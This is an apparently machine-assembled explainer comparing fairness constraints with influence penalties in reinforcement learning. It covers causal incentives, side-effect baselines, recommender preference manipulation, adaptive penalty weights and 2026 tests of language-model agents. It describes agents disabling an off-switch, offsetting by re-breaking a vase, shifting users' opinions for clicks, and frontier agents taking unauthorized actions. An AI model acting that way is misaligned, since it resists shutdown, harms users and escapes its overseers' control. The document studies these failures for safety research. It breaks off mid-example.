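# What independence constraints in algorithmic fairness teach about penalizing influence on protected variables

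## What do fairness constraints and influence penalties have in common?

Algorithmic fairness is the branch of machine learning research that studies automated decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job interview or release before trial. Much of it concerns constraints that keep a protected variable, such as sex or race, from affecting the decision. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, has a smaller set of similar-looking tools, meant to keep the program from changing some designated part of the world. The simplest is the influence penalty, a term in the training objective that reduces the program's reward in proportion to how much it has changed the protected variable.

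Consider a bank that trains a model on past loans to predict which applicants will repay. Its decisions must not depend on sex. Even if the bank leaves sex out of the model's inputs, the model can still treat women worse, because occupation, income and career breaks all carry information about sex. Whether this counts as discrimination is a matter of legal dispute in the United States. For nearly fifty years, Regulation B, the federal rule on credit discrimination, contained an "effects test" that could make a lender liable for a neutral-looking policy that disadvantaged women more than men. On April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the test and declared that the underlying statute does not recognize such liability, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. The change took effect on July 21, 2026, according to *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, a bulletin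 from the law firm Husch Blackwell. The ban on treating applicants differently because of their sex remains.

A news recommender raises the mirror-image problem. It picks articles for each user, and its reward is clicks. Opinions affect clicks and articles affect opinions, so one way to earn more clicks is to give users more predictable opinions. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call a variable of this sort "delicate": it is hard to say what value it ought to have, and deliberate pressure on it easily does harm. A person's political beliefs are one of their examples. The recommender must not change those beliefs, or at any rate must not use them as a lever. (These turn out to be different requirements.)

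### Three statistical criteria

Write A for the protected attribute, Y for the true outcome (1 if the applicant would repay) and D for the decision (1 if the bank grants the loan). The sign ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and a vertical bar means "given". Most statistical definitions of fairness are close relatives of one of these:

- Independence, or demographic parity: D ⊥ A. Men and women get loans at the same rate, P(D=1 | A=man) = P(D=1 | A=woman).
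- Separation: D ⊥ A | Y. Among people who would repay, men and women have the same chance of a loan, and the same goes for people who would default.
- Sufficiency: Y ⊥ A | D. Men and women who get loans repay at the same rate, and men and women whom the bank turns away would have repaid at the same rate.

Each has a version that uses a numerical score instead of D. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2020) associates separation with the applicants' point of view, because separation compares people who are in fact alike, and sufficiency with the lender's, because the lender knows only the prediction when making the decision.

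An example shows how much the criteria can differ. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for loans, and 60 in each group would repay. The bank knows a lot about the men and chooses carefully among them, but it knows little about the women and picks among them at random.

| Loans granted | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Among those who would repay | 48 of 60 (80%) | 30 of 60 (50%) |
| Among those who would default | 2 of 40 (5%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
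| Among all applicants | 50 of 100 (50%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |

Independence holds exactly. Separation fails, because a woman who would repay has a 50% chance of a loan and a man who would repay has an 80% chance. Sufficiency also fails, because 96% of the men with loans repay, compared with 60% of the women. The bank could fix both failures here by learning more about its female applicants. When the groups' underlying repayment rates differ, however, it generally can't satisfy all three criteria.

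Independence ignores Y, which is why the lottery passes. People use the criterion for the same reason, because outcome data can be wrong in ways that differ between groups, and a constraint that depends on Y inherits those errors. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of credit history that records only loans from formal banks, which undervalues applicants from immigrant communities where people lent to each other informally. American hiring practice uses a loose form of independence, the four-fifths rule, under which an employer risks liability if one group's hiring rate falls below four fifths of another's. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2021) examines the natural moral defence of independence, that one should enforce it exactly when group differences in the predictive features come from injustice or bad measurement. The paper gives two counterexamples,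 so that rule does not settle when to use the criterion.

The recommender's designers face a similar problem. They could reward the system for leaving users with good political opinions, but then someone would have to specify which opinions are good. Farquhar and colleagues instead try to remove the system's incentive to influence users' opinions at all. In both fields, designers often restrict dependence rather than rely on a target they cannot specify or do not trust.

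### Agents, states and rewards

In reinforcement learning, the program is called an agent, and it acts in steps. At each step the environment is in some state, which includes everything about it that affects what happens next. The agent observes all or part of the state, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. The environment then moves to a new state that depends on the old state and the action. A policy is the agent's rule for turning observations into actions, and training adjusts the policy to increase the expected total reward.

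Farquhar and colleagues split the state into a delicate part, z, and a robust part, s, which the agent may freely influence. Their test case is a simulated recommender from earlier work, with ten types of user and ten types of article. A user's current interest in an article type sets the chance of a click, and each click earns a reward of 1. Users who click become more loyal and visit more often, and users grow more interested in whatever they see. Loyalty belongs to s, because winning it by good service is fine, while preferences belong to z. Ordinary training gradually favours predictable users and makes their tastes even more predictable.

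Leaving z out of the reward doesn't avoid that, because z and s interact. Preferences affect clicks, and clicks affect the reward. The bank that deletes sex from its inputs has a similar problem because, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, a large set of other inputs may predict the deleted attribute well. In both cases, the designer leaves out the explicit reference to the variable, but it stays connected to the result through intermediate variables. The comparison is an inference, although each half of it is well established separately.

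### Observing and intervening

So far "depends on" has meant a statistical relation, which isn't enough for the recommender. A causal graph represents variables as points and draws an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Everitt, Fox and colleagues stress in *Incentives from a causal perspective* that information travels along an arrow in both directions, while influence travels only forwards. Rain and wet ground are evidence of each other, but wetting the ground with a hose doesn't cause rain. Observing a variable means learning its value and updating on everything connected with it. Intervening means setting its value from outside, which cuts it off from its usual causes without changing how it affects other variables. The notation do(D=d) means setting D to d, and Z with a subscript d is the value Z would then take.

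Now picture two recommenders. One shows left-wing articles to left-wing readers and right-wing articles to right-wing readers, all of them so set in their views that nothing they read moves them. The article and the reader's later opinion correlate perfectly, and there is no influence whatever. The other recommender shows every reader the same inflammatory piece and shifts the lot of them. Its choice of article never varies, so the choice is statistically independent of everything, opinions included. Copied word for word from lending, the independence criterion would fail the harmless system and pass the harmful one. (This follows from the definitions on a toy case. It is not a finding about any deployed recommender.)

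Lending mostly avoids this problem because an applicant's sex comes before the bank's decision, and no decision changes it. Any dependence between the two must therefore come from causes that precede the decision. *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* (Ashurst, Carey and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from hiring in which gender affects the choice of degree and the degree affects the chance of passing a test. Among the men, 80% have maths degrees and 20% statistics, with the proportions reversed for women. Maths graduates pass 51% of the time and statistics graduates 49%, so the true pass rates of men and women differ by only 1.2 percentage points. A model that sees only the degree and is trained only for accuracy will predict a pass for every maths graduate and a fail for every statistics graduate, so its predicted pass rates for men and women differ by 60 points. Ashurst and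 colleagues prove that a gap wider than the one in the true outcomes can be optimal whenever a useful input is statistically associated with the protected attribute, even if the association comes from a shared cause and the attribute does not cause the input.

Both constraints can be written as comparisons between interventions, but they limit effects in opposite directions. Causal versions of fairness limit the protected attribute's effect on the decision by comparing the decision under do(A=a) with the decision under do(A=a′), where a and a′ are two values of the attribute. An influence penalty limits the decision's effect on the protected variable by comparing that variable under the agent's policy with the same variable under a baseline, such as a policy of doing nothing or of recommending at random. The baseline plays roughly the same role as a′, but somebody has to choose it, whereas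 the data already contain both values of an attribute such as sex.

### Both cases in one diagram

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) uses causal influence diagrams to analyse both a fairness problem and a manipulation problem. A causal influence diagram is a causal graph that includes decision nodes, where the agent chooses, and utility nodes, whose expected sum the agent maximizes. Arrows into a decision node show what the agent observes before it chooses.

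For fairness, the relevant concept is the response incentive. A variable X has one if every optimal policy responds to it, meaning that some intervention on X would change the decision in some circumstances. The graph rules out this incentive unless a chain of arrows leads from X to an observation W, another leads from the decision to the utility, and W still carries information about the utility once the decision and all the other observations are known.

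Their example is a model that estimates a driver's accident risk from home address and marital status. They assume that race affects where people live and that address affects the rate of recorded accidents, though not of actual ones. Age affects accidents, but nothing the model observes depends on age, so age has no response incentive. Marital status is an input but doesn't help the prediction, so an optimal model can ignore it. Race is the only protected attribute with a response incentive, because it affects address, which does help the prediction.

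The connection with fairness is a theorem. A decision is counterfactually fair if, for a person with given observed characteristics and attribute a, changing the attribute to a′ and letting the consequences run through the model leaves the distribution of the decision as it was:

P(D with A set to a′ = d | observations, a) = P(D = d | observations, a).

Carey and colleagues prove that some optimal policy is counterfactually fair with respect to a protected attribute A if and only if A has no response incentive. If A has a response incentive, every counterfactually fair policy achieves less than optimal utility. Counterfactual fairness can also be too strict, since it forbids effects of the attribute that run through a legitimate qualification. Path-specific effects are the usual tool for allowing them.

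For the recommender the concept is the instrumental control incentive, which the 2020 paper calls simply a control incentive. An agent has one over X when influencing X is a means to higher utility. The formal definition splits the decision's effects in two. Hold the agent's optimal decision in place for everything else, but let X take the value it would have had under some other decision d. If the expected utility comes out different,

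E[U with X as under d | observations] ≠ E[U | observations],

for some d and some set of observations that can arise, and this is so for every optimal policy, then the incentive is there. The graphical test is much shorter than the one for response incentives. There must be a chain of arrows that starts at the decision, passes through X and ends at the utility.

In a social media feed, posts affect a user's opinions, which in turn affect what the user clicks. Carey and colleagues propose to break this chain at the second link by rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. Posts still affect opinions, but the system is no longer rewarded for changing them.

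Both tests are better at ruling out an incentive than at establishing one. If the path is missing, no model that fits the graph has the incentive, whereas a path that is present shows only that at least one such model has it, and the system at hand may not be that model. The tests also don't measure how strong an incentive is, a limitation that Everitt and colleagues acknowledge.

An agent with no incentive to influence a variable can still influence it. In Farquhar and colleagues' simulation, a recommender that picks articles at random still shifts users' preferences somewhat, because users come to like whatever they see. Removing the incentive is enough only where undirected nudges do little damage, a property they call stability and concede seems hard to prove of any real system. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, uses a separate term, the impact incentive, for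 a tendency to influence a variable either as a means or as a side effect. This is arguably the true mirror image of the response incentive, since both concern the whole causal effect between decision and variable, regardless of its purpose. An influence penalty also covers the whole effect, because it penalizes accidental influence as well as useful influence.

### What corresponds to what

Carey suggests comparing specifications for controllable AI with those for fairness, hoping to find general principles for safe design. Proofs or worked examples support some of the similarities below, while others are only inferences from the definitions.

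| Fairness | Influence penalties | Basis for the match |
|---|---|---|
| Protected attribute, upstream of the decision | Protected state variable, downstream of the decision | Demonstrated: Carey and colleagues treat examples of both in one framework |
| Response incentive on the attribute | Instrumental control incentive on the state variable | Each graphical test is proved; the concepts are not exact mirror images |
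| Counterfactual fairness | No influence relative to the baseline | Inference |
| Independence of decision and attribute | No direct counterpart, since correlation is not influence | Inference, from the two toy recommenders |
| Removing the attribute from the inputs | Removing the variable from the reward | Inference; each half is established separately |
| A proxy among the inputs | Another state variable that gives the agent the same leverage | Inference; Carey and colleagues warn of the problem |

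The analogy could fail for at least three reasons, the most obvious being that an agent's effects accumulate over time. Standard evaluations of a predictive model, as Mitchell and colleagues describe them, treat decisions as one batch and assess each separately, so they leave out what happens when people change their behaviour in response. In the recommender simulation, preferences update at a rate of only 0.003 per step, but training runs for 2,000 steps. The incentive definitions above cover a single decision, and Everitt and colleagues see two ways to extend them to several. One can hold all the agent's other decisions fixed, which is unrealistic because policies adapt. Or one can treat the whole policy as a single decision, which works only for a lone agent and no longer shows which choice the incentive attaches to.

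Agents can also find new ways to influence a protected variable. A loan model has a fixed list of inputs and can only approve or reject an application, so any proxy for sex is on that list, and an auditor can check it. An agent with a wide choice of actions may influence the protected variable, or another variable that serves the same purpose, through a path missing from the diagram. Training reinforces such a path if it increases reward. How much worse this makes the proxy problem is probably an empirical question and will depend on the agent. Theory offers limited help so far. Carey and colleagues caution that the absence of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable can act as its proxy, and Everitt and colleagues list a formal understanding of proxies as an open problem.

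Finally, the protected variable may be part of the training process. In a mild version of this, a bank learns who repays only from people it lent to, so its refusals affect its future training data. Loan decisions don't change the formula the bank uses to score its model, but an agent's actions might change the formula used to score the agent. Farquhar and colleagues include the case where the delicate variable is the physical implementation of the reward function. A penalty for tampering is unenforceable in that case, because the altered mechanism may no longer impose it.

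## How is an agent penalized for influencing a variable?

Almost every influence penalty adjusts the agent's reward at each step by the same formula:

total reward = task reward − λ · d(current state, baseline state)

The deviation measure d measures how far the current state is from the baseline, and the weight λ sets how much reward the agent loses per unit of deviation. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) showed that a poor baseline and a poor deviation measure cause different kinds of bad behaviour. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) reviews the field using the same breakdown, with the weight as a third source of problems.

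Most of the early work tried to discourage side effects in general rather than protect a named variable, because a designer can't list everything an agent might break. Krakovna and colleagues give two examples. One agent has to cross a room quickly with a vase in its way, and another has to make an omelette. By default, the first will break the vase and the second will break eggs, and both changes are irreversible. A rule against all irreversible changes would save the vase but make the omelette impossible. A penalty with the right weight can handle both cases, because it outweighs the second or two saved by walking through the vase but not the reward for making the omelette.

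### Choosing the baseline

Krakovna and colleagues tested their options in gridworlds, which are toy environments where an agent moves between squares on a small board. The agent learned over 10,000 episodes by keeping a table of how much future reward to expect from each action in each state. Each gridworld also had a second score for whether the agent had done the job safely, where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 is the misbehaviour that the gridworld tests for. The agent never received this score.

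The result for each penalty comes from whichever of eight weights between 0.1 and 300 gave the best safety score. This favors the penalties, since a designer who could compute the safety score would hardly need a penalty. The failures are therefore more informative than the successes, because they happened even at the best of the eight weights.

The most obvious baseline is the starting state. In the Sushi gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person, who eats it when it arrives. The agent earns 50 for reaching a goal square and can get there just as fast whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt on the way. Nobody can un-eat sushi, so once the person eats, the world has moved irreversibly away from its starting state and the agent pays for it. With two of the three deviation measures, the agent learned to take the dish away and scored 0. An agent with no penalty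 at all scored 0.8. The same baseline in a news recommender would charge for opinions that readers changed on their own, and so would give the recommender a reason to stop them. (This is an inference from the gridworld result.)

The inaction baseline instead compares the world with how it would look if the agent had done nothing since the episode began. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent isn't penalized when the sushi is eaten, and every penalty with this baseline came close to a perfect score in Sushi. The baseline fails in a different gridworld, where a belt is carrying a vase towards a fall and the agent gets a reward of 50 for lifting it off. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent is penalized for it until the episode ends. Its best plan is to lift the vase off, collect the reward, and put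 the vase back on the belt to break, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. Agents with several versions of the penalty did this and scored 0, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.98. Most of the versions that prevented offsetting penalized only irreversible losses. Lifting a vase off a belt is reversible, so the agent received no penalty for it and had nothing to offset.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced a third option, the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step and takes the agent's earlier actions as given. The agent receives one penalty for lifting the vase, and putting it back does not cancel that penalty. Every penalty that Krakovna and colleagues combined with this baseline did well in both the Sushi and the Vase gridworlds.

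This baseline misses delayed effects. Suppose the agent puts a vase on the belt. One step later the vase is intact whether or not the agent acted, and by the time it falls, its presence on the belt is part of the baseline. The usual fix is to simulate the future with and without the action, keeping the agent idle afterward in both cases, and compare the results. These simulations, called rollouts, need a model of the environment. Lindner and colleagues point out that an idle rollout misjudges any action that only makes sense as part of a sequence. If the agent is considering a jump, for instance, the rollout leaves out the landing because the simulated agent does nothing after it jumps.

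Lindner and colleagues also describe a case where an agent should undo its own effects. An agent on its way to the shops opens the front door, and the wind will knock over a vase in the hall unless the agent closes the door behind it. With rollouts, the stepwise baseline penalizes the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door. Closing the door doesn't reduce the penalty, so the agent has no reason to do it. Opening the door is only a means to the errand, whereas in the belt example the intact vase was the point of the task. They suggest using a causal graph to distinguish the two cases, by forbidding the agent to undo anything that the goal causes and letting it undo the rest. They have no version of this rule for tasks without a clear goal state.

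Both inaction baselines also assume that doing nothing is harmless. But if a driving agent lets go of the wheel on a winding road, the car crashes. Krakovna and colleagues note that when the baseline is a crash, the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car. Someone would have to specify a safer default, such as following the road, and the researchers don't know how to do that in a way that works across tasks.

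### Measuring the deviation

Krakovna and colleagues compare three deviation measures. The first is unreachability, which asks how hard it would be to get back to the baseline state:

d = 1 − R(current; baseline)

R(x; y) is 1 if the agent is already at y and 0 if it can never reach y from x. In the discounted version, R also shrinks with the number of steps needed to reach y.

Unreachability gives any irreversible action the maximum penalty of 1, so breaking a hundred vases is penalized no more than breaking one. In the Box gridworld, the agent has to push a box out of its way. The short route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays for good, and a slightly longer route leaves it somewhere recoverable. Neither route lets the agent restore the exact original arrangement, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box. Both routes therefore get a penalty of 1, so the agent took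 the short one and scored 0 under every baseline. Unreachability did pass the Sushi test with the starting-state baseline, but only because the penalty was stuck at its maximum whatever the agent did.

Relative reachability looks at every state instead of just one. It averages how much harder each state s has become to reach, compared with the baseline:

d = average over s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

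Pushing the box into the corner makes every arrangement with the box elsewhere unreachable, so it carries a larger penalty than pushing the box aside, and the agent takes the longer route.

Attainable utility, the measure that Turner and colleagues propose, replaces reaching states with pursuing goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions r, and V_r(x) is the most reward an agent could collect from state x if r were its goal:

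d = average over r of |V_r(baseline) − V_r(current)|

Damage tends to be bad for many goals at once. A broken machine hinders every plan that needs it, including one the designer intended but failed to write down. Turner and colleagues tested this in five gridworlds with auxiliary rewards made of random numbers. They used thirty reward functions by default, but five were enough to avoid side effects. If the values of different goals were unrelated, we would expect to need an enormous number of random reward functions before one resembled "don't break things".

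The results of Krakovna and colleagues for the Sushi, Vase and Box gridworlds fit in one table.

| Deviation measure | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | Fails Box | Fails Box, and Vase if discounted | Fails Box |
| Relative reachability | Fails Sushi | Fails Vase, unless it charges only for irreversible losses | Passes all three |
| Attainable utility (charging for gains and losses) | Fails Sushi | Fails Vase | Passes all three |

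Attainable utility normally penalizes gains in ability as well as losses, including gains in the agent's ability to do what its designers want. Turner and colleagues justify this by pointing to the off-switch. If doing nothing leads to shutdown, then the baseline is a state in which the agent can achieve nothing, and disabling the switch counts as a gain. A measure that penalized only losses would not discourage this. Krakovna and colleagues found the same problem in a gridworld with an off-switch. Under the inaction baseline, agents trained with the loss-only versions of relative reachability and attainable utility disabled the switch, while agents penalized for both gains and losses left it alone. However, penalizing both also gives the agent less reason to make useful changes.

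Even then, delay can nearly eliminate the penalty. In an example from Turner and colleagues, the agent will be shut down unless it disables the switch within two steps, and the only auxiliary goal is to stay on, at 1 point per step. A reward k steps away is multiplied by γ^k. Disabling the switch at step one is worth 1/(1−γ). Doing nothing at step one is worth γ/(1−γ), because an agent with that goal could still disable the switch at step two. The difference, which determines the penalty, is exactly 1. If disabling the switch were compared with an actual shutdown, the difference would be 1/(1−γ), or 250 at their γ of 0.996. Their simplest version of the method, which has no rollouts, failed the off-switch test for this reason.

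A general penalty can also treat harmless changes as worse than harmful ones. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. It will choose a reaction that gives off a little poison over one that gives off a lot of oxygen. Adjusting λ doesn't help, because the system shuts the plant down if the weight is high and still chooses the same reaction if it is lower. To do better, the deviation measure has to include some judgement of which effects are bad, but much of the appeal of a general penalty was that it avoided that judgement.

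### Penalizing shifts in user preferences

One solution is to specify which variable needs protection. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll et al., 2022) does this for the preferences of people who use a recommender. It represents preferences and articles as vectors and models a user's engagement with an article as the product of the two, so engagement with the same article can differ under different preferences.

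Carroll and colleagues use two baselines. The first is the user's initial preferences. They concede that an agent trained on this baseline alone would try to keep people as they are, which is the usual flaw of starting-state baselines. The second is the preferences the user would have developed with a recommender that picks at random. They call these shifts "natural" and treat them as a rough substitute for having no recommender. The deviation is the engagement that the user's actual preferences give, minus the engagement that the baseline preferences would have given for the same articles. A recommender can therefore change people's tastes without being penalized, as long as the articles it shows them would have suited their baseline preferences equally well.

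The training objective adds three scores with equal weight: engagement by actual preferences, by initial preferences and by natural preferences. This is equivalent to the general formula, because taking engagement by actual preferences, subtracting a third of each deviation and multiplying by three gives the same sum.

The experiment used simulated users, partly because nobody can check the answer against a real person's true preferences. The users' tastes started around one point on a circle, and the simulation made users choose more predictably when their tastes were in two other regions. A recommender could thus raise engagement by shifting their tastes there. Carroll and colleagues compared a short-sighted recommender, which maximizes immediate engagement, with recommenders trained by reinforcement learning (RL) to maximize it over time.

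| Score for the articles chosen | Short-sighted, no penalty | RL, no penalty | RL, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| By actual preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| By initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| By natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, long-term training raised engagement by shifting users' preferences so far that the articles would have had no value to them under their initial preferences. With the penalty, most of that shift disappeared. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, though it is about 30%. The rise in the sum isn't independent evidence that the penalty is a good one, because they trained the recommender to maximize that sum. The two middle rows are more informative. Under the penalty, the articles suit users' initial preferences better than their actual ones, 6.21 against 5.28, so the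 deviation from the initial preferences is −0.93 and the penalty has become a small bonus. Because this deviation measure can be negative, a recommender can raise its score by going past the baseline.

A real system would have to estimate preferences from behaviour, so Carroll and colleagues repeated the training with a user model fitted to 7,500 simulated histories of what users saw and chose. Measured by the true preferences, the sum rose from 3.36 without the penalty to 15.52 with it. The user model overestimated the sum without the penalty, at 7.17, but still correctly ranked the penalized recommender higher. All of these results assume that the designer knows how users choose among articles, and they come from a simulation that Carroll and colleagues deliberately built to reward manipulation.

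### Penalizing what actions reveal

Cundy and Ermon (2020), in *Privacy-Constrained Policies via Mutual Information Regularized Policy Gradients*, also protect a named variable, but from a different danger. Their agent acts on someone's behalf, and an observer who sees its actions should not be able to work out a sensitive fact about that person. The penalty is the mutual information between the action a and the sensitive variable u at the same step:

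I(a; u) = E[log P(u | a) − log P(u)]

This is the average amount by which seeing the action improves a guess about u. It is zero exactly when the two are independent.

The main test is an assistant that connects its owner to websites through one of four mirrors, over ten steps. The owner has one of four internet addresses. The mirror that matches the address gives a reward of 1 per step, and the others give 0.5. The assistant can also spend one step buying a VPN, a service that hides the address, after which every mirror gives 0.9. Without the penalty, the assistant always picked the matching mirror and earned 10, but its choices revealed the address, leaking 1.38 of a possible 1.39 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). With the penalty, it bought the VPN first and then always used the same mirror. This earned 8.10, the most possible under the constraint, and cut the leak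 to 0.0047 nats. Picking mirrors at random from the start would have been just as private but, by simple arithmetic from the same rewards, would have earned only 6.25 on average. An existing privacy method that adds noise earned about 7.5 at its noisiest setting and still leaked 0.11 nats.

Like a fairness constraint, this penalty limits how much the action depends on the protected variable, not how much the action affects it. Cundy and Ermon prove that it is equivalent to demographic parity for single-step episodes. One of their tests is a fairness problem in which an agent gives food aid to simulated households based on census data from Washington, D.C., with race as the sensitive variable. The penalty removed the information about race from the aid decisions without changing final incomes much, but it did so by making aid partly random, where before it had gone strictly to households below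 the poverty line. Cundy and Ermon are unsure whether independence is a sensible notion of fairness for sequential decisions.

In another of their tests, the agent pushes a particle towards the centre of a plane while random forces disturb it, and one of the two coordinates is sensitive. Under the penalty, the particle drifted much further along the sensitive coordinate. The agent could no longer let its pushes depend on that coordinate, so it stopped correcting the drift.

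A recommender can pass an independence test while shifting all its readers' opinions, and this penalty could encourage it to do so. By definition, mutual information with u can't exceed the uncertainty in u, so an agent that can change u can lower its penalty by making u the same for everybody. Cundy and Ermon don't propose their penalty as a guard against manipulation.

### A penalty is a price

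A small example from Farquhar and colleagues illustrates the weight λ. An agent has to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long path is too slow and gives a reward of 1. The short path gives a reward of 10, but a person is standing on it. The agent can push the person into the river, which gives no reward in itself, and then take the short path. The protected variable is the person's position.

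With no penalty, the agent pushes the person into the river, because the short path gives a reward of 10 and the long path gives 1. With a one-time penalty of w for pushing, taking the short path is worth 10 − w, so the agent leaves the person alone only if w is more than 9. Farquhar and colleagues use a penalty of 11, which reduces the value of pushing to −1. But if the short path gave a reward of 100, the penalty would have to be more than 99, even though the harm to the person would be the same. With a penalty of 11, the agent would still push, because it would get 89. In general, the penalty has to exceed the difference between the best the agent can do with the forbidden influence and the best it can do without it, and the designer would need to know that difference in advance.

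The baseline affects the threshold too. The calculation above charges once, as a stepwise baseline would. An inaction baseline charges at every step the person spends in the water. In the original example that means twice, once after the push and once after the walk, so any weight above 4.5 would do. Cundy and Ermon's penalty would charge nothing at all, because the person always starts on the path and the agent always pushes. (Both results are worked out here from the published definitions.)

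If the agent is instead constrained to maximize its reward without pushing anyone, it takes the long path whether the reward for the short one is 10, 100 or a million. Farquhar and colleagues' own method, the path-specific objective, also leads the agent to take the long path here, and it has no weight to set.

Lindner and colleagues describe λ as a Lagrange multiplier, the weight at which an agent penalized for its deviations behaves just like one under a fixed limit on them. In the ice-cream example, any weight above 9 has the same effect as the prohibition. This equivalence holds only for the rewards the designer had in mind, and it fails once the agent finds a more rewarding violation. A designer who knew the most that any violation could earn could set the weight above that amount, and the penalty would then work as a prohibition.

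A very high weight, chosen for safety, can also keep the agent from doing its task. In Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 but ended the episode, so the agent could no longer pursue any auxiliary goal. Under their scaling, the penalty for this loss was exactly the weight, λ. The net reward was therefore 1 − λ, and with any weight above 1 the agent never finished the task. The common way to find a good weight is to start high and lower it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that the range of useful weights can be so narrow that a designer misses it and goes straight from an agent that does nothing to one that does damage.

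*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) uses a prohibition. The agent pursues its own objective only among options that satisfy an acceptability constraint. The paper contrasts this with earlier work that puts the task first and reduces side effects only as far as a set loss of performance allows. The difficulty with a strict ordering is that someone has to set the constraint correctly in advance, because no reward, however large, will lead the agent to violate it.

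### Tests on current agents

The experiments above date from 2018 to 2022 and used lookup tables, small networks and simulated people. Today's agents are mostly language models that can send email, edit files and run code, and they still cause side effects. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks to 11 frontier models and checked the record of each run for actions the user had not authorized, such as writing to the wrong object or contacting the wrong person. Such actions occurred in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The rate was highest for ambiguous requests, at 38.8%. These tests did not include a penalty, so they show only that the problem persists.

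*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested a penalty on harmful favours between language-model agents, where some favours damage the work of an absent team. The penalty cut the rate of harm among risky favours from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also reduced the share of favours granted from 77.5% to 70.5% and lowered the requesting agents' success rate by the same margin.

*RLVP* (2026) trains a language-model agent with a reward for the outcome and a penalty for each step that breaks a rule, such as changing something before reading it or repeating a request that has just been refused. On simple administration and customer-service tasks, agents trained only on outcomes broke the rules in nearly every episode. With the penalty, violations fell almost to zero and task success stayed high. On a harder benchmark, the penalty cut harmful actions about sixfold, but the small model tested rarely solved the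 tasks with or without it. That result is therefore weak evidence about whether a capable agent would give up a large reward to keep the rules.

These penalties are easier to apply than the ones in the gridworlds, because a program can check directly whether an agent broke a rule or damaged someone's work, without working out what would have happened otherwise.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) stays closer to the original idea, adapting attainable utility to language-model agents. It replaces the auxiliary goals, whose values are hard to compute, with a panel of overseers. An overseer can be a smaller model, a simple rule or anything else that scores actions. The penalty adds up how much each overseer's score for the proposed action differs from its score for a cautious default, such as doing nothing or deferring to a human. The agent takes the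 action that maximizes usefulness minus λ times this penalty.

They also stop treating λ as a fixed number. After each action the system checks whether something bad happened and adjusts the weight:

new λ = old λ + η · (loss − target)

The loss is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, the target is the violation rate the designer will accept, and η sets the size of each adjustment to λ. With a target of 5%, a violation raises λ by 0.95η and each step without one lowers it by 0.05η, so nineteen clean steps cancel one violation. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run violation rate converges to at most the target, even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent meets, provided a high enough λ makes the agent safe. They tested the method on software repairs, where weak overseers faced a stronger, deliberately misaligned agent, and on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games that records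 unethical acts. Violation rates were close to the targets in both tests.

In the ice-cream example, the penalty now rises each time someone ends up in the river. The designer no longer has to guess the reward for taking the short path, but does have to accept some pushes, and the system has to detect each one. Detection is feasible in a game that records unethical acts. It is much harder for a recommender, which gets no signal when it has shifted a reader's opinions and would need something like Carroll and colleagues' user model to estimate the loss.

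## Can a constraint block only the illegitimate routes of influence?

An influence penalty is the same whether a recommender shifts a reader's tastes by accident or to get more clicks. Many designers want a narrower rule, under which the agent may affect people's tastes while doing its job but gains nothing from that effect. Fairness researchers looked for a similar rule after finding that statistical criteria can't distinguish discrimination from an ordinary use of relevant information.

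### Two lenders with identical statistics

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed separation as a fairness criterion, under the name "equalized odds". It also contains an example that counts against separation and every other criterion of its type.

In the first scenario, a lender knows each applicant's group A and has a record F of their finances. Group predicts repayment, and the record depends on group only through repayment. The most accurate score is R = A + F, so two applicants with the same record but different groups get different scores. In the second scenario, group affects wealth W, and wealth alone determines the chance of repayment. The most accurate score is R = W, so equally wealthy applicants get equal scores. Most people would object more to the first lender than to the second.

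Hardt and colleagues chose the numbers so that group, score and outcome have the same joint distribution for both lenders. Group and repayment each take the value +1 or −1. In the first scenario, 88% of group +1 repay and 12% of group −1 do, and the record is the repayment value plus standard normal noise. For an applicant from group a with score r, group membership contributes 2a to the log-odds of repayment (the logarithm of the chance of repaying divided by the chance of defaulting). The record, which is r − a, contributes 2(r − a). The total is 2r, which depends only on the score. In the second scenario, the log-odds at wealth w are 2w, and wealth has the same distribution within each group as the first lender's score.

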